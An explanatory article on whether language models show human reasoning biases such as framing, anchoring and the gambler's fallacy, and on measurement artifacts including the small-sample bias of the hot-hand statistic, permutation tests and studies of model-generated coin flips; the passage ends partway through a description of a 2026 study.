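# Humanlike reasoning biases in AI models: real effects and measurement artifacts

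## What it means to say that a model has a human reasoning bias

A reasoning bias is a tendency for judgments to depart from a stated standard in a predictable direction. Psychologists have documented dozens of them in people. For example, an irrelevant high number pulls people's estimates upward (anchoring), and a run of heads on a fair coin leads many people to expect tails (the gambler's fallacy). Since 2022, researchers have put the same kinds of question to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and have often reported the same errors. Some of those errors shrank, reversed or disappeared when researchers repeated the test with the options in another order, a different statistic or a proper comparison, while others remained. The same choices of method can also hide a real bias.

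### The experiment on people

Researchers usually test people for a reasoning bias by giving them two versions of a problem that should get the same answer. The bias is the difference between the two sets of answers. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave 152 students a problem about a disease that threatens to kill 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain. The other has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. 72% of the students chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 read the same problem described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme, 400 people die. Under the other, there is a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 do. Only 22% of this group chose the certain programme. Both groups faced the same choice, since saving 200 of 600 people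 means losing 400, so the wording alone changed the certain programme's share by 50 percentage points.

Neither answer is wrong by itself, since a cautious person can reasonably choose the certain programme and a bolder one can gamble. The only requirement is that the preference should not change with the description. Other test items have a right answer. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 cents, but people are tempted to say 10 cents. The bias here is giving that particular wrong answer, so somebody who says 30 cents has made a mistake without showing the bias.

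An experimenter can also give both versions to the same person. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) describes a classic pair of questions from 1979. People first imagine they have received $1,000 and choose between a further $500 for certain and an even chance of a further $1,000 or nothing. Most take the $500. They then imagine they have received $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Most now gamble, although both questions offer the same choice of final sums, $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000.

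Researchers need to state the standard they use, because it determines which answers count as errors. Someone who gambles in both versions of the question is consistent. But when Bini and colleagues scored a question of this type, they counted only the cautious choice in both versions as rational. They put gambling in both versions in a residual category for answers that were neither rational nor human-like.

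### How a language model gives an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, each about the size of a word or part of one. It uses the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because the draws are random, the same question can get different answers.

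A setting called temperature changes the probabilities before each draw. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is proportional to p^(1/T). For a question with two possible answers, A at 70% and B at 30%, a temperature of 0.5 raises the share of A to 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 60%. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so the answer is always A. A bias experiment run at temperature 0 can therefore miss a shift in the probabilities. If A has a probability of 90% in one version of a question and 60% in the other, the experiment records A both times.

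Experimenters who use a higher temperature therefore ask each question many times and work with percentages or averages. Bini and colleagues collected 100 answers per question at temperature 0.5 and treated each call to the model as one participant. When they needed the "same" participant to answer both versions, they put both into a single prompt and told the model to treat the scenarios as separate. Treating calls as participants has a limit, because 100 answers to one question show precisely how the model responds to that question but not how it would respond to another question with the same trap. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) made 12,350 calls to seven models but had only five items for each bias, so the tests for single biases used five values.

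A model's answer can also depend on whether it writes out its reasoning first, because it computes each new token from the text so far, including its own written steps. *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023) measured the difference on 150 puzzles built like the bat and the ball. GPT-3-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT, gave the tempting wrong answer to 80% of them. Adding the line "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" reduced that to 29%, but correct answers rose only from 5% to 28% because many of the written solutions went wrong in some other way. When an instruction stopped ChatGPT-4 from explaining itself, its rate of tempting wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%.

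Newer "reasoning models" write a long chain of steps before every answer. The user can request a longer or shorter chain, but the requested length poorly predicts the actual length. Kraishan asked GPT-5.1 for up to 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning, and the model produced about 117 on average at each setting.

### From GPT-3 to the large test batteries

The claim that models share human biases began with GPT-3. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave its largest version twelve classic items at temperature 0. It answered six correctly and made the common human mistake on the other six. Small changes to an item could break this resemblance. In one item, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the task is to pick the cards that test the rule "a vowel on one side means an even number on the other". GPT-3 correctly chose A and 7, while most people choose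 A and 4. When the same cards were shown in the order 4, 7, A, K, it chose A and K, which is neither the correct answer nor the common human mistake. Binz and Schulz also warned that GPT-3's training text probably included such famous items.

Hagendorff and colleagues wrote new puzzles to avoid that problem and gave them to 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4. The tempting error made up 55% of answers from people, 80% from GPT-3-davinci-003, 15% from ChatGPT-3.5 and 0% from ChatGPT-4. The biases seemed to have appeared in earlier models and disappeared in later ones. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) is consistent with that pattern. It repeated classic tasks on the latest commercial models and did not find the errors that earlier studies had reported.

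Larger sets of tests gave more mixed results. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) built 30,000 tests for 30 biases and found each bias in at least some of 20 models. In *The Bias is in the Details*, Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7, and reported answers consistent with a bias at average rates between 17.8% and 57.3%. In October 2026, Kraishan reused 30 of the items from Malberg and colleagues on models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and found anchoring in the same direction as in humans but framing in the opposite direction. The study by Bini and colleagues is dated January 2026 but tested older models, the newest from the generation of GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini 1.5. The large models in that study mostly answered questions about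 probability and evidence correctly, and gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences.

### Three claims under one name

"The model has a human bias" can mean that its answers differ between two versions of a question, that they differ in the same direction as people's answers do, or that they differ for the same reason. Each of these claims is stronger than the one before it and needs further evidence.

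A study of legal judgment shows how they come apart. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, took six real criminal cases from Poland, simplified, each with an incriminating and an exonerating part, and asked for a rating of guilt from 1 to 10. They varied which part came last. In about half of the trials they also asked for an interim rating after the first part. They ran 720 trials on each model and compared the ratings with 715 that judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people had given in an earlier experiment. The average final ratings were:

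| | Exonerating part last, one rating | Exonerating part last, with interim rating | Incriminating part last, one rating | Incriminating part last, with interim rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | 5.38 | 5.77 |
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | 4.77 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | 5.02 | 5.35 |

People and both models rated guilt higher when the incriminating evidence came last, so both models showed the human effect of evidence order. In people, giving an interim rating exaggerated the effect of whatever came last, lowering the final rating after exonerating evidence and raising it after incriminating evidence. In GPT-4o, it raised the final rating in both orders. A study that looked only at cases with the incriminating evidence last would therefore have reported the human effect in GPT-4o. The general upward push in GPT-4o is well established, because the average effect of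 an interim rating differed clearly between people and models (p < 0.001). Whether the dependence on order also differs is less certain, because the test for that was far from significant (p = 0.35).

Bessis and colleagues repeated the experiment at temperature 0.2 and found that the average ratings correlated almost perfectly with those at temperature 1 (0.996 for GPT-4o, 0.989 for GPT-5.2). This is only limited evidence that the effect of order stayed the same. Most of the variation in ratings is between the six cases, some of which look far more damning than others, so the correlation would stay high even if the effect of order had changed a good deal.

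A score must be able to go below zero to show whether a model's bias runs in the same direction as people's. Kraishan uses the signed bias score s = k(μ_T − μ_C)/(n − 1), where μ_C is the average option number without the biasing element, μ_T is the average with it, n is the number of options on the scale, and k is +1 or −1, whichever makes the human direction positive. If people's answers move up on an 11-option scale, a model whose average moves from 5 to 7 scores 2/10, or +0.2, and a model whose average moves from 5 to 3 scores −0.2. Both models are equally sensitive to something that should not matter, but only the first shifts in the same direction as people.

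When an item has a right answer, whether a model's mistake reflects a human bias depends on which wrong answer it gives. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave twelve tasks ten times each to seven models from 2023, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Every model made the humanlike error less often than other errors. GPT-3.5 made it most often, in 21.7% of its answers, but made other errors in 44.1%. The same model often gave quite different answers to the same task on different runs.

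The claim about reasons is the hardest to test. Tversky and Kahneman explain their result by saying that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further gain or loss counts for less. A model could make the same choices just because its training text contains many examples of people choosing that way. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) names such text as one cause of biases in models. It also names the later stage of training in which human raters, who have biases of their own, score the model's answers.

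Changing a puzzle's wording can narrow down why a model gets it wrong. In an earlier version of the puzzle study, *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) removed the phrase "more than" from the bat-and-ball puzzles, and GPT-3 solved all of them. The phrase that misleads people therefore also misled the model, though they add that nothing like the human feeling of ease occurs inside it. When Binz and Schulz told GPT-3 that the bat costs $1.00 more than the *bat*, it still answered that the ball costs 10 cents, which suggests that it was relying on memory.

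Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *CogBias* that a model's answers alone cannot show whether a bias is a stable feature of its computation or a surface sensitivity to the prompt. They altered the internal activity of two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, during the computation, which cut the share of biased answers by 26–32%. This is evidence that the bias has a location in the model, but it does not show whether people arrive at their answers in a similar way.

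### Bias, random error and measurement artifact

Suppose an experimenter asks a model the disease question ten times in each wording. The model chooses the certain programme seven times when the outcomes are described as lives saved, and five times when they are described as deaths. This gap of 20 percentage points is in the same direction as the human bias, but three quite different models could have produced it.

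The first model has a bias, because its true probability of choosing the certain programme is 70% in one wording and 50% in the other. The second model's true probability is 60% in both, so its gap is random error, meaning chance variation between sets of draws. With only ten draws per wording, a model like the second shows a gap of 20 points or more in the human direction in about a quarter of runs, and a gap at least that large in the opposite direction in another quarter.

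The wording doesn't affect the last model's choices either, but the order of the options does. It picks the certain programme 70% of the time when that programme is listed first and 50% when it is listed second. The experimenter happened to list it first in the lives-saved version and second in the deaths version. The resulting 20-point gap between the versions is a measurement artifact, a result produced by the way something was measured and not by the thing measured.

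| Source of the gap | 10 answers per wording | 1,000 answers per wording | 1,000 answers, options swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 20 points | about 20 | about 20 |
| Random error | 20 points, by luck | about 0 | about 0 |
| Artifact | 20 points | about 20 | about −20 |

Collecting more answers reduces random error, but it leaves an artifact in place and makes it look more certain. This model really does tend to choose the first option, and a study of option order would be right to report that, but the tendency is unrelated to whether the outcomes are described as lives or deaths. If the options were listed in the opposite order, the same tendency would cancel a true framing effect of 20 points, and the experimenter would report no bias.

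Artifacts can enter a bias experiment in four places. The first is the statistic, because some formulas produce an apparent bias even when there is none, as the success rate after a streak does in a short sequence. The second is the presentation of the question, including the order and labels of the options. The third is the interpretation of the answer. In 7.2% of its responses, one of the models that Kraishan tested gave a raw quantity, such as a percentage, where the prompt asked for an option number, and researchers have to decide how to score such responses. Knipper and colleagues let models answer freely and inferred the choice from which option the text mentioned and how positive the nearby words were. The fourth is the comparison. Random guessing would give the "human" answer to 50% of two-option questions, so a model that gives it to 40% has not shown a humanlike bias.

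## Why the success rate after a streak is too low in short sequences

A natural way to look for streaks in a series of coin flips, basketball shots or choices is to find every place where a streak occurred and calculate how often it continued. The result is a conditional frequency, the share of successes among cases that meet a condition, here coming right after a streak. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that for a fair coin, this share averages less than 50% in a sequence of limited length, though most people would expect 50%. For any coin or player with a fixed chance of success, the share likewise averages less than that chance.

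The success rate after a streak is an estimator, a rule for estimating an unknown quantity from data. The gap between its average value and the true value in short samples is called small-sample bias. This bias comes from the formula, so it appears even in sequences of coin flips.

### Three flips of a fair coin

Suppose somebody flips a fair coin three times and, after every head, writes down the result of the next flip. There are eight equally likely sequences. TTT and TTH leave nothing to write down, because neither has a head among its first two flips. The other six give these results:

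| Sequence | Results written down | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

The six shares add up to 2½, so their average is 5/12, or about 41.7%.

The coin is still fair, and the middle column contains four heads and four tails. The average is below one half because these eight results do not count equally. Each of the six sequences has a weight of 1/6 in the average, so a result alone in its row has a weight of 1/6, while a result in a pair has a weight of 1/12. Three of the four single results are tails, and three of the four paired results are heads. Heads therefore have a total weight of 1/6 + 3/12 = 5/12, and tails have 3/6 + 1/12 = 7/12.

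Heads tend to fall in sequences with more recorded results because a head causes the next flip to be recorded too. If the first two flips are heads, the second and third flips are both recorded, and the two results share the weight of one sequence. If the second flip is a tail instead, it is the only result recorded and carries the sequence's full weight. The effect is stronger for longer streaks. After three heads in a row, a fourth head means that the next flip also follows a streak of three, while a tail means that none of the next three flips can. Only the last flip of a sequence is unaffected, since no flip comes after it.

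### The formula and the size of the bias

For streaks of length one, if a sequence of n flips contains h heads in random order, the expected share of heads after a head is exactly (h − 1)/(n − 1), because setting aside one head as the earlier flip leaves h − 1 heads among the other n − 1 flips. In the table above, the two sequences with one head average 0, the three with two heads average 1/2, and the one with three heads gives 1. The average over all six is again (0 + 3/2 + 1)/6 = 5/12.

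The number of heads varies from sequence to sequence. If p is the chance of heads, averaging over all sequences with at least one result to write down gives

E = [p − (1 − (1 − p)^n)/n] × [n/(n − 1)] / [1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)]

For n = 3 and p = 1/2, the first bracket is 1/2 − 7/24 = 5/24. Multiplying by 3/2 gives 5/16, and dividing by 3/4 gives 5/12, as before. For ten flips of a fair coin, the expected share is about 44.5%.

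Janisch (2024), in *Alternative proof for the bias of the hot hand statistic*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to read:

E = p/(1 − (1 − p)^(n−1)) − (1 − p)/(n − 1)

The first term is slightly above p because leaving out the sequences without usable heads raises the average. The second term lowers the expected success rate, and it shrinks as the sequence grows. At n = 10, the first term is 0.501 and the second is 0.056.

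Longer streaks have no such simple formula, but simulation can measure the bias. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, simulated 100,000 sequences of 100 fair flips. They compared the share of heads after a streak of heads with the overall share, and also with the share after an equally long streak of tails. Without bias, both differences would average zero.

| Length of streak | After heads, minus overall share | After heads, minus after tails |
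|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 points | −1.0 points |
| 2 | −1.6 | −3.2 |
| 3 | −4.1 | −8.0 |
| 4 | −9.0 | −17.7 |

In 100 flips, the expected share of heads after three heads in a row is about 46%. The bias is twice as large in the second comparison because the share of heads after a streak of tails is too high by the same amount. For a fair coin, the bias in the first comparison is approximately −(2^k − 1)/(2n), where k is the length of the streak and n is the number of flips. It roughly doubles with each flip added to the streak and halves when the sequence length doubles. For streaks of three, the formula gives a shortfall of 3.5 percentage points in 100 flips, slightly less than in the simulation, and about a third of a point in 1,000.

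### When the bias disappears

One solution is to pool the counts by adding up the successes after a streak across all sequences and dividing by the total number of flips that follow a streak. *Hot Hands, Streaks and Coin-flips* (Gusfield, 2018) works through the case of four flips and a streak of one head. Of the 16 possible sequences, 14 have a head in the first three flips. Averaging the share of heads after a head across these 14 sequences gives 40.5%. Together, they contain 24 heads in the first three positions, and 12 of those are followed by another head, so the pooled share is 50%. When only a few sequences are observed, the pooled share still has a small bias, which vanishes as the number of sequences grows.

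Pooling can create the opposite bias if the sequences come from sources with different success rates. Suppose we pool two long sequences of equal length, one from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and one from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Half of all the flips are heads, but 68% of the flips that follow a head are heads, because most heads come from the first coin. The pooled data therefore look streaky even though each coin's flips are independent.

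Longer sequences also reduce the bias, but longer streaks require more flips. In 100 flips, the expected share of heads after a single head is only half a percentage point too low, while Miller and Sanjurjo calculate that the expected share after five heads in a row is only 35%.

They also describe a way of counting that has no bias even in short sequences. For streaks of one, it amounts to reading from left to right, writing down the flip after a head, and looking for the next head only after that flip. The share of heads for HHT is now 1 instead of 1/2, because the second head was already counted as a result and cannot also start a new case. The six three-flip sequences then average exactly 1/2, because a result no longer affects how many other results count.

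The bias is also absent when the experimenter supplies the streak. Suppose the experimenter tells a person or a language model that a coin has landed heads three times in a row, asks for a prediction of the next flip, and starts afresh each time. Each question produces one answer, and all answers have equal weight. If 600 out of 1,000 answers are "tails", the streak estimator cannot be the cause of the excess of tails, although the order of the options still could be.

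### False reversals and hidden streaks

The bias can look like a gambler's fallacy (expecting tails after a run of heads). Suppose an experimenter collects many ten-flip sequences written by people or language models, calculates the share of heads after a head in each sequence, and averages those shares. A source that behaves like a fair coin will average about 44.5%. An experimenter who compares this with 50% will report that the source alternates too often.

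Miller and Sanjurjo illustrate the same mistake with a lottery ticket. A seller flips a fair coin four times and records each flip that follows a head. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are heads, or if there is nothing to record, the seller starts again. The ticket is worth $4, less than the $5 that seems fair, because only four of the ten equally likely sequences that settle the bet win.

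They also suggest that the bias could help explain why people hold the gambler's fallacy, though this is only one possible explanation. Someone who sees many short sequences, and remembers the success rate after a streak in each but not how many flips it was based on, would see what looks like a tendency for streaks to reverse.

The bias can also hide a real tendency to repeat. If a basketball player always has a 50% chance of scoring and takes 100 shots, their success rate will on average be 8 percentage points lower after three hits in a row than after three misses in a row. If another player shoots better after hits, and this raises the measured difference by 8 percentage points, the difference becomes zero and the player looks random.

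### The basketball dispute

Something like this happened in *The Hot Hand in Basketball* by Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky (1985), one of the best-known studies of human error. The "hot hand" is a tendency for success to follow success, and players and fans almost universally believe in it. The 100 fans surveyed for the study expected a player who makes half of his shots to make 61% after a hit and 42% after a miss. To test whether players are streaky, the researchers had 26 members of Cornell University's teams each shoot from a distance at which they would score about half the time. Most took 100 shots.

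The players made 49% of their shots after three hits in a row and 45% after three misses. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.49), so the researchers called belief in the hot hand a "powerful and widely shared cognitive illusion". That view remained the academic consensus for about three decades.

Miller and Sanjurjo used the same data but compared the differences with the −8 points expected from a player without a hot hand, instead of with zero. The uncorrected differences averaged +3 points among the 25 players for whom both rates exist. After a correction based on each player's hit rate and number of shots, the average was +13 points, with a standard error of 4.7, and the difference was positive for 19 of the 25. The largest correction, for a man who had taken only 50 shots, raised his difference from +7 to +24 points.

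Correcting for this bias also changes the result of a later replication with Olympic players. Each player took only 40 shots, so the expected difference without a hot hand was −20 percentage points. The correction turns the observed difference of −2 percentage points into about +18.

Some critics objected to the unit of analysis. *That error the “hot hands” guys say that everyone makes?* (2015), a post on a University of Richmond blog, questions whether any real person would average a set of averages in this way. Gusfield compares the procedure to dividing American houses into a handful with more than 30 bathrooms and millions with fewer, then averaging the two group averages, which would give about 17 bathrooms per house. He mainly criticizes the newspaper coverage for telling readers that a head follows a head only 40.5% of the time. He accepts that Miller and Sanjurjo understood the difference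 between that average of averages and the chance that a head follows a head.

The objection is correct about coins, but it does not make the 1985 analysis valid. That study calculated a separate pair of percentages for each player and tested whether the players' differences averaged zero, so it gave equal weight to players, not to shots. Pooling the shots leads to a similar result. Miller and Sanjurjo found a difference of +17 points when they pooled them, but this figure is too high if some players are better than others, for the same reason as in the two-coin example. Adjusting for each player's level brings the streak bias back, and after correcting for that too, they found a difference of +13.9 points, with a standard error of 5.8.

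Gilovich has maintained that the correction does not change the original conclusions. *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, says he is at least half right, but wrong to claim that there is no evidence of a hot hand.

Ritzwoller and Romano accept the bias but also argue that the data can reveal little. If a researcher separately tests ten players whose hits and misses are random, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one is about 40%, and it is higher with 26 players. After adjusting for the number of tests, Ritzwoller and Romano consistently found evidence of streaks in only one player, known as Shooter 109. He missed his first nine shots, and later missed 15 out of 18 before making 16 in a row. When they removed him and tested the remaining players together, only one of the eight tests was still significant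 at the 5% level.

This does not show that the other players had no hot hand, because the experiment had little chance of detecting an effect of realistic size. Ritzwoller and Romano consider a case in which half of the players shoot 3.8 percentage points better after three hits and 3.8 percentage points worse after three misses. Their approximation implies that the 1985 experiment, with 2,515 shots, had about a one-in-four chance of detecting this, and that a four-in-five chance would take roughly 17,000 shots.

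In *A Cold Shower for the Hot Hand Fallacy*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2024) acknowledge that the earlier reversal relied largely on one statistic and on data too weak to test individual players. They then analysed four shooting experiments, including repeated sessions over six months, and found strong evidence of hot hands both across experiments and within the same players over time.

The 1985 finding of no hot hand therefore no longer stands, but people may still overestimate the effect. Believing in a hot hand is a bias only to the extent that the belief overstates how streaky players really are. Ritzwoller and Romano found no existing measure of people's beliefs that could be compared directly with players' measured streakiness.

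### How a permutation test works

A permutation test compares a statistic with the values it takes when the same data are in random order. If a source has a constant chance of success and ignores its past results, every order of those results is equally likely. The reordered sequences have the same length and the same number of successes as the real one, so the small-sample bias affects them all alike. A short sequence such as HHHTTT is enough to show the steps:

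1. Calculate the statistic for the real sequence. Three flips follow a head, and two of them are heads, so the share is 2/3.
2. Recalculate it for every possible order. Three heads and three tails have 20 orders. The share is 0 in four of them, 1/3 in six, 1/2 in six, 2/3 in three and 1 in one.
3. Count the orders with a share at least as high as the real one. There are four, so the p-value is 4/20, or 0.20. HHHTTT looks streaky, but it is no real evidence against a fair coin.
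4. To estimate the size of the effect, subtract the average over all orders from the real value. The average here is 0.40, so the estimate is 0.67 − 0.40 = +0.27. Comparing with 0.50 would have given only +0.17.

A test for the gambler's fallacy counts the orders with a share at least as low as the real sequence's. HTHTHT has a share of 0, which also gives a p-value of 0.20.

Longer sequences have too many possible orders to list. For example, 50 hits in 100 shots can be arranged in more than 10^29 ways. The researcher can instead draw, say, 9,999 random orders and add the real one. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2025) explain in *Randomization Inference* that the p-value remains valid as long as the real order is counted. With several players or models, the researcher shuffles each sequence separately and then averages the statistic, because mixing results between sequences would make differences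 in skill look like streaks.

Ritzwoller and Romano proved that only permutation tests keep the false-alarm rate at exactly the chosen level for sequences like these. Ignoring the bias makes a test for streaks too conservative. With 100 flips and streaks of three, a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 2%. A test for reversals that ignores the bias produces false alarms too often.

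The choice of streak length still matters. When Ritzwoller and Romano applied the test to all the 1985 players together, comparing shots after hits with shots after misses, the p-value was 0.146 for streaks of one, 0.040 for two, 0.004 for three and 0.072 for four. A researcher who tries every length and reports the lowest p-value will too often find streakiness that isn't there, so the length has to be fixed in advance. A low p-value also doesn't show that one shot affects the next, because a player who gradually tires will have more hits early on and more misses later, which also looks streaky.

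### How a null simulation works

In a null simulation, the researcher runs the full analysis on data simulated without any bias. The data match the real experiment in the number of sequences, their lengths and the success rate, and they go through every step of the analysis, including the rules for discarding sequences and the method of averaging them. Repeating this thousands of times gives the range of results to expect from an unbiased source, and the researcher can then see where the real result falls.

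If a program simulates 1,000 sequences of ten fair coin flips and averages each sequence's share of heads after a head, the result will nearly always be close to 44.5%. A model that scores 44.5% therefore shows no sign of the gambler's fallacy. A score of 38% would indicate a real tendency to reverse, and a score of 50%, which looks neutral, would indicate a tendency to repeat.

Unlike a permutation test, a simulation needs an assumed success rate. Miller and Sanjurjo used each player's observed hit rate, so their correction is approximate, whereas subtracting the average over all orders is exact for a source without streaks. But a simulation can handle data that make no sense in another order, such as a series of bets in which each loss reduces the money left for the next.

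Neither correction is exact when the source really is streaky. Miller and Sanjurjo simulated players with true hot hands and found that the downward bias was usually larger than for players without one. A correction that assumes no hot hand therefore tends to leave the estimate too low. A researcher can check by building an effect of known size into simulated data and measuring how much of it the analysis recovers.

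## Coin flips and repeated choices produced by models

The success rate after a streak could easily make a language model look as if it commits the gambler's fallacy, but no critic appears to have overturned a published study of models on these grounds. The main studies avoid this problem because they use other statistics. Most use the alternation rate, the share of neighbouring pairs in which the two outcomes differ. A ten-flip sequence always has nine neighbouring pairs, and each pair differs with probability one half for a fair coin, so the average alternation rate is exactly 50% at any sequence length.

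Some researchers still repeat older claims without the correction. Huang and colleagues (2026) cite the 1985 basketball study as showing that perceived streaks are consistent with random variation. They also write that models inherit the gambler's fallacy, citing a 2023 study of sequence prediction by Hagendorff and colleagues. The puzzle study that Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski published that year used problems like the bat-and-ball problem, not predictions after a streak.

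### Writing, predicting and stating a probability

A researcher can ask a model to write a sequence of flips, to predict the next flip after a given history, or to state the probability of heads. For a fair coin, the only correct probability is 50%, so a single answer can be wrong. Heads and tails are equally good predictions, so a bias in predictions shows only as a pattern across many histories. Similarly, HTHTHTHT is as likely as any other sequence of eight flips, so it suggests a bias only when a model writes it repeatedly.

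*One Sequence Is Enough* (2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues in which models understood a stated probability but struggled to draw samples from it. The gambler's fallacy is a belief about what will happen next, so a model's poor imitation of coin flips is only indirect evidence of the fallacy.

When each conversation asks for only one flip, the model has no streak to react to, so the results show only whether it prefers heads or tails. That preference can depend on the language of the prompt. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that several recent models split their coin tosses almost evenly in one language and nearly always gave the same answer in another.

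### Sequences written in one reply

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked six models to flip 20 coins. They used the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 from 2024. To compare the results with earlier experiments on people, they split each sequence into overlapping windows of eight flips and counted the alternations in each window. A window has seven pairs of adjacent flips, so a fair coin averages 3.5 alternations. Most models averaged around five, or 71%, even at high temperatures, while people alternate about 60% of the time. At temperature 0, GPT-4 often alternated strictly between heads and tails.

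Averaging the share of heads after a head across windows this short would have given only 43.3% for a fair coin, making the coin seem to alternate almost as often as people do. Counting every alternation avoids this bias. However, the windows overlap, so the 13 windows from one sequence provide much less evidence than 13 separate sequences would.

The format of the answer had a larger effect than any small-sample bias. The researchers asked for 100 sequences with spaces between the letters and 100 without:

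| Model | Alternation rate with spaces | Without spaces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68% | 60% |
| Llama 3 8B | 65% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 38% |

A study that asked for flips without spaces would have reported that the two Llama models produce too many streaks. One possible cause is that, without spaces, a single token can contain two flips, such as HT. Van Koevering and Kleinberg blocked such tokens to check whether they explained why Llama 3.1 alternated less in some tests. Its alternation rate stayed almost unchanged, but the model had produced no such tokens before the block, so this check could not have detected an effect.

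Changing the story in the prompt had less effect on whether the models favored alternation or repetition. With spaces between the letters, the models alternated in more than half of adjacent pairs whether the prompt described coins, dice, a random walk or a string of bits. The rate was highest, up to 80%, when the prompt asked for 20 patients to be assigned to treatment or control, where researchers often want groups of equal size. Copying from training text is an unlikely explanation for the alternation, because in six large text collections, an H in a string of Hs and Ts was followed by another H 62–81% of the time. These strings were mostly in computer code.

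Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, tested OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on weighted coins. They set the probability of tails at 13 values from 5% to 95%, collected 200 sequences per model at each value, and cut each sequence to 50 flips. They measured the alternation rate and the length of the longest run of identical outcomes. The longest run depends on the length of the sequence and averages about six for 50 fair flips. They therefore compared the models with simulated coins with the same average share of tails, a form of null simulation.

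At every stated probability, text-davinci-003, a model from late 2022, alternated more than the simulated coins, and its longest runs were shorter. GPT-4 showed the same pattern more weakly, and ChatGPT showed no clear bias. ChatGPT's result is hard to interpret because most of its sequences got stuck repeating tails when the prompt asked for more tails than heads. This repetition lengthens the runs and could hide a tendency to alternate in the rest of the data.

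When the prompt gave a 50% probability, most models from text-davinci-003 onward mainly repeated "Heads, Tails", but at 49% or 51% they did not. The researchers' main figure shows the results for 51% rather than 50%, so it understates how regular the sequences for a fair coin were.

A simple rule reproduced part of the pattern by setting the probability of tails at 2p − m, where p is the stated probability and m is the share of tails among the last five flips. If a fair coin has given four tails in five flips, the rule lowers the chance of another tail to 1 − 0.8, or 20%. Bigelow and colleagues also calculated how often each outcome followed each sequence of three flips. They did the same for simulated flips, which would have exposed any small-sample bias.

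With digits instead of coins, a model can avoid repeats even more strongly than people do. Harrison (2024), in *A Comparison of Large Language Model and Human Performance*, collected 10,000 sequences of the digits 0 to 9 from the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5. The measure was the share of neighbouring pairs with the same digit, which averages 10% for random digits at any sequence length, so the streak bias does not affect it. GPT-3.5 repeated a digit in 0.1% of pairs, compared with 7.6% for the 37 people in an earlier study. A sequence of 300 digits would therefore have roughly 30 repeats from a random source, 23 from people and fewer than one from the model. Using each digit equally often does not explain the model's low rate, because 30 copies of each digit in random order would still give repeats in 9.7% of pairs.

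People often count up or down. In the same data, 16.9% of their pairs were a digit followed by the next lower one, compared with 9% expected by chance. Only 7.8% of GPT-3.5's pairs were, so although it exaggerated the human avoidance of repeats, it reversed the tendency to count.

Newer models still have trouble producing random sequences of two symbols, such as coin flips. To do this well, a model must give both symbols nearly the same probability at each step. *FLIPS* (2026) reports that models generally did so less than 25% of the time, and uses the resulting patterns to identify which model wrote a sequence.

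### Ten choices with the history visible

*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, November 2026) separated choosing a probability from acting on it. The study tested three open models (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). It includes a game called matching pennies. In the stated-probability task, which has no opponent or prizes, the model is told to choose one of two letters, such as J and F, with probability π and the other with probability 1 − π.

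Foster used nine values of the probability π, from 1/100 to 99/100, with 12 versions of the prompt for each value. The versions combined three pairs of letters, both ways of assigning the letters and both listing orders. Each decision started in a new conversation. For each value of π, each open model made 480 decisions and each commercial model made 120.

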